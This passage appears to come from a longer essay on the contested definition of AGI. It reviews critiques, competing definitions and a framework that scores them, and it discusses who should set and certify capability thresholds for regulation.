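Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender are mainly concerned about the promises this vagueness allows. By their account, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which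 the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

A financial interest is a good reason to check a definition, but it doesn't make the definition wrong. Financial interests don't all favour the same verdict either. A company may want investors to think AGI is close and regulators to think it is far away. Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Some definitions come from people with nothing to sell, such as Gubrud, who was worried about arms races.

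The term affected researchers' status before it affected share prices. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term began to spread, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). She thinks it divided researchers into those seen as doing meaningful work and everyone else, although "narrow" projects such as game-playing programs later helped the whole field.

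Rejecting the word can also lead people to dismiss the technology. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That description is hard to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has helped improve mathematicians' best results on prime numbers. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) argues that the political left has ceded the debate about AI to the right by refusing to engage seriously.

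### Values inside the definitions

*Unsocial Intelligence* makes a subtler objection, that intelligence is a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates. When we call someone brave, for example, we describe their behaviour and also approve of it. A definition of AGI likewise includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, so paid care work counts more clearly than unpaid care for a relative.

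Some of these judgements are hard to spot. Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent achieves goals, whatever the goals are, so a machine that efficiently turned the world into paper clips could score very highly. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that a definition of intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. The choice affects whether developers aim for machines that always obey or machines that sometimes object.

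The paper also criticises definitions that treat intelligence as a property of individuals. One criticism is that most benchmarks test one system working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment supports this, because tests of single agents would have missed the teams' failures. The other is that a firm or a whole society could be what has the intelligence. This is easier to accommodate, because a definition can treat a team of AI agents as one system. Testers would then need to compare it with a team of people, since a thousand agents outperforming one accountant wouldn't prove much.

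If a definition of AGI contains hidden value judgements, they should be stated, but AGI is still worth defining. The concept of health also combines description with value judgement, and doctors still measure blood pressure and argue openly about how high is too high. The harder question for Morris and colleagues is whether one scale can serve all their purposes, which include comparing models, measuring progress and assessing risks. To assess risks, a regulator would need the separate scores as well as the overall level.

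### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a single aim for the whole field. They describe six "traps" that they think it makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
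| Presuming value-neutrality | Political and ethical choices pass as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goals |
| Generality debt | Researchers call a tool "general" to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say |

They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them and a wider range of people to set them.

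The traps are real, but the claim that AGI makes them worse needs more evidence. Researchers can chase benchmark records in any part of AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue mostly from examples and don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Someone could compare, for instance, how often each kind of result replicates. ARC-AGI is a difficult case for their argument, because an interest in general intelligence led to a fairly specific test, though they doubt that its benefits outweigh the harm of another publicised race for high scores.

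They also consider whether better definitions would solve the problem. They can't rule this out, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps, but they think the term's cultural associations will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have one overall goal, they would prefer "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a better purpose than building AGI, but it is even less specific, and a researcher couldn't use it to choose between working on memory and vision.

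### Will anything happen when AGI arrives?

In May 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability marks a sudden change in AI's effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They say AGI will not be obvious, and will not be important immediately because businesses will need decades to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity.

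The argument depends on distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give it. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients, so we can't find out just by testing the system in a laboratory. Economic definitions of AGI therefore describe the state of the world as much as the machine, and we can't tell whether a system meets them until it has spread through the economy.

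This is a strong argument about economic effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that a company's declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event". At the time, a declaration could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring than they suggest. People can choose to supervise AI closely, but companies were already selling agents that worked with little supervision.

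They do allow for one possible discontinuity, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give it more prominence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In November they called AI transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they still thought that human and organisational change would set the pace of its effects. The first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so they do think a threshold other than AGI is worth watching for. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

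### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the "general" in AGI. Co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has called general intelligence "complete BS". The paper argues that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that they seem general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers easily beat him, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

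Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argues that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are never unlimited, so in practice people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

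Both sides can be right, because one describes what people could learn without limits and the other describes what they can do within those limits. But "general" doesn't normally mean "universal". A general practitioner, for example, can't treat every disease. People can learn law, plumbing and Portuguese, while a chess program can't learn any of them, and that difference is large enough to deserve a name.

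Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits, and any rule for predicting the last digit from the first two is right for exactly four of them, so no rule can beat guessing if every sequence is equally likely. But the world has patterns, so a learner can do well at a huge range of real problems without doing well at every conceivable one.

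They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. The definition drops the word "general" but still requires great breadth. It also leaves "useful" undefined, and a tester still has to choose which tasks to time. More recently, LeCun remarked in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that real intelligence shows when one solves new problems without prior training, which is close to Chollet's view. He objects to the name "AGI" more than to what Chollet is trying to measure.

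### Clear from afar, vague close up

Irving responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up without being incoherent. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London knows which way to go. On the outskirts, whether the driver has arrived depends on whether "London" means the orbital motorway, the boundary of Greater London or the old City in the middle, but nobody concludes from this that London doesn't exist.

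Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses nearly the same picture to reach the opposite conclusion in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when AI could do little more than filter spam or read postcodes, because it pointed towards something much more capable. Now AI is inside the cloud. It meets some definitions and falls well short of others, so the term no longer points anywhere in particular. Todd wrote in early 2026 that AI did not yet meet the most prominent definitions, because it was still worse than almost all humans at some tasks. That is compatible with Toner's claim, but it suggests that AI had not gone very far into the cloud.

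Irving's analogy defends the concept of AGI well against the charge of incoherence, but it is a weaker defence of using the word today. London's boundaries surround the same centre, so a driver who keeps heading for it will cross them all. AI progress is more uneven, and a system can become far better at mathematics without getting any closer to meeting a definition that requires long-term memory or a body. If the definition requires consciousness, greater ability may never bring the system closer. Even in London, people manage without one agreed boundary, because the traffic charge and local taxes each have their own.

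### An essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, even if they use the concepts competently and know all the facts. People use these "essentially contested" concepts to praise as well as describe. Each concept has several parts that people weigh differently, and it can change as new cases arise. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie also thought that the sides must recognise a common exemplar, an original example that they all claim to follow.

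*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI has several of these features but leaves open whether it has an exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Goertzel and Pennachin chose not to use humans as their standard and LeCun denies that humans are general, so AGI is at best a partial fit.

Some of the disagreement is also simpler than anything Gallie had in mind. Two people who mean different things by "bank" can end their argument by using two words. If everyone said "charter AGI" and "ten-ability AGI", testers could settle many disputes about whether a system qualifies. People would still disagree about which of the two deserves the attention that "AGI" now gets, and better test results alone won't settle that because it is a disagreement about what matters.

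Contested concepts can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement about privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Disagreement about AGI has had a similar benefit, since critics keep pointing out missing abilities, such as learning on the job. But when a contract or a law uses the term, somebody has to choose a definition for that purpose, even while the disagreement continues.

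### Scoring the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which J. E. Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, offers a way to assess such choices. The framework, called DAF-AGI, does not define AGI. It rates definitions on how well they would let independent judges decide whether a system qualifies. The five criteria are whether the definition provides a usable test, whether it requires breadth, whether it makes clear if the system must act autonomously, whether it specifies a standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. These are the ratings:

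| What the definition measures | Usable test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks (a composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a scale (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
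| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. The audit produces no score, because a definition can be technically excellent and still leave every decision to one company.

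Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could hold only under the performance-based definition, and only if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It was indeterminate under the charter, because there was no evidence that AI could replace most workers. The other three definitions did not support it. The claim sounds convincing partly because it uses Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult but omits their requirement that a system match that adult on every ability.

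The match between the claim and the performance-based definition is less surprising than it seems, because Aguilera Briones wrote the claim and also assembled the definition from common ways of talking about AGI. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The conclusion about learning efficiency relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which GPT-5.5 has since far exceeded.

The ratings are one person's judgement, and nobody has tested whether others would agree. One example suggests they might not. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets the top rating for having a usable test, which requires that others could reproduce its results. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, so another rater could reasonably have rated it "partial". Aguilera Briones acknowledges these limits and presents the framework as plausible, not validated.

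### Naming the abilities instead

Toner would replace "AGI" with whatever the speaker means by it. Under this approach, someone who expects a sudden change would name the cause, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This makes it easier to see what two people disagree about. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* points out that it also makes their claims easier to prove wrong.

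The public would lose little if experts dropped the term "AGI", since, according to Todd, only about 10% of people seem to know what the letters stand for. But more specific phrases can have the same problems. Someone still has to say which humans "as adaptable as humans" refers to, and adaptable at what. A list of separate abilities can also leave out whether one system has them all, which matters to a worker whose job combines twenty of them.

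For AI far beyond today's, Toner suggests "superintelligence", which is also vague but refers to something still distant enough for the term to be useful. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that Donald Trump proposed at the United Nations in September 2026 calling today's leading AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. If the name catches on, "superintelligence" will have the same problem as "AGI".

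### Who writes the threshold?

Naming specific abilities still leaves open who decides when a system has them. OpenAI's preparedness framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities without needing a definition of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, its leadership makes the final decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons when it changes the rules.

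Suppose such a framework required extra safeguards for any model that "substantially" helped beginners to make a dangerous virus. In a trial, beginners with the model complete 20% more of the steps than beginners without it. The company has a release planned for next week and decides 20% isn't substantial. A public health agency, which would have to deal with an outbreak, might decide that it is. If the company can also rewrite the threshold, the agency may not be able to rely on winning the same argument again. Who writes the rule would matter even if the company were honest.

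These roles can be separated. Anthropic's scaling policy also leaves certification to the company, but it includes a public record of changes and aims for independent external review. OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 agreement went further by including a panel of outside experts, but the public had no say in it.

Countries that buy AI from abroad have even less influence. The 19 countries in a Latin American index of AI receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. Aguilera Briones argues that governments in this position need "definitional sovereignty", meaning the ability to examine an imported definition, certify systems under it and refuse later changes. They would not have to write every standard themselves, and the necessary expertise would cost less than computing power. The argument fits Aguilera Briones's wider research programme,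 which the paper discloses as an interest.

A researcher can define AGI in any way that helps an experiment, as long as readers know the definition, and two companies can define it however they like in a contract that affects only them. A legal definition needs more supervision because a law binds people who had no part in writing it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. Legislators therefore have to choose a threshold for the particular harm they want to prevent. They should consult the people whom that harm would affect, and they should not let the company selling the system decide whether the system has crossed the threshold.
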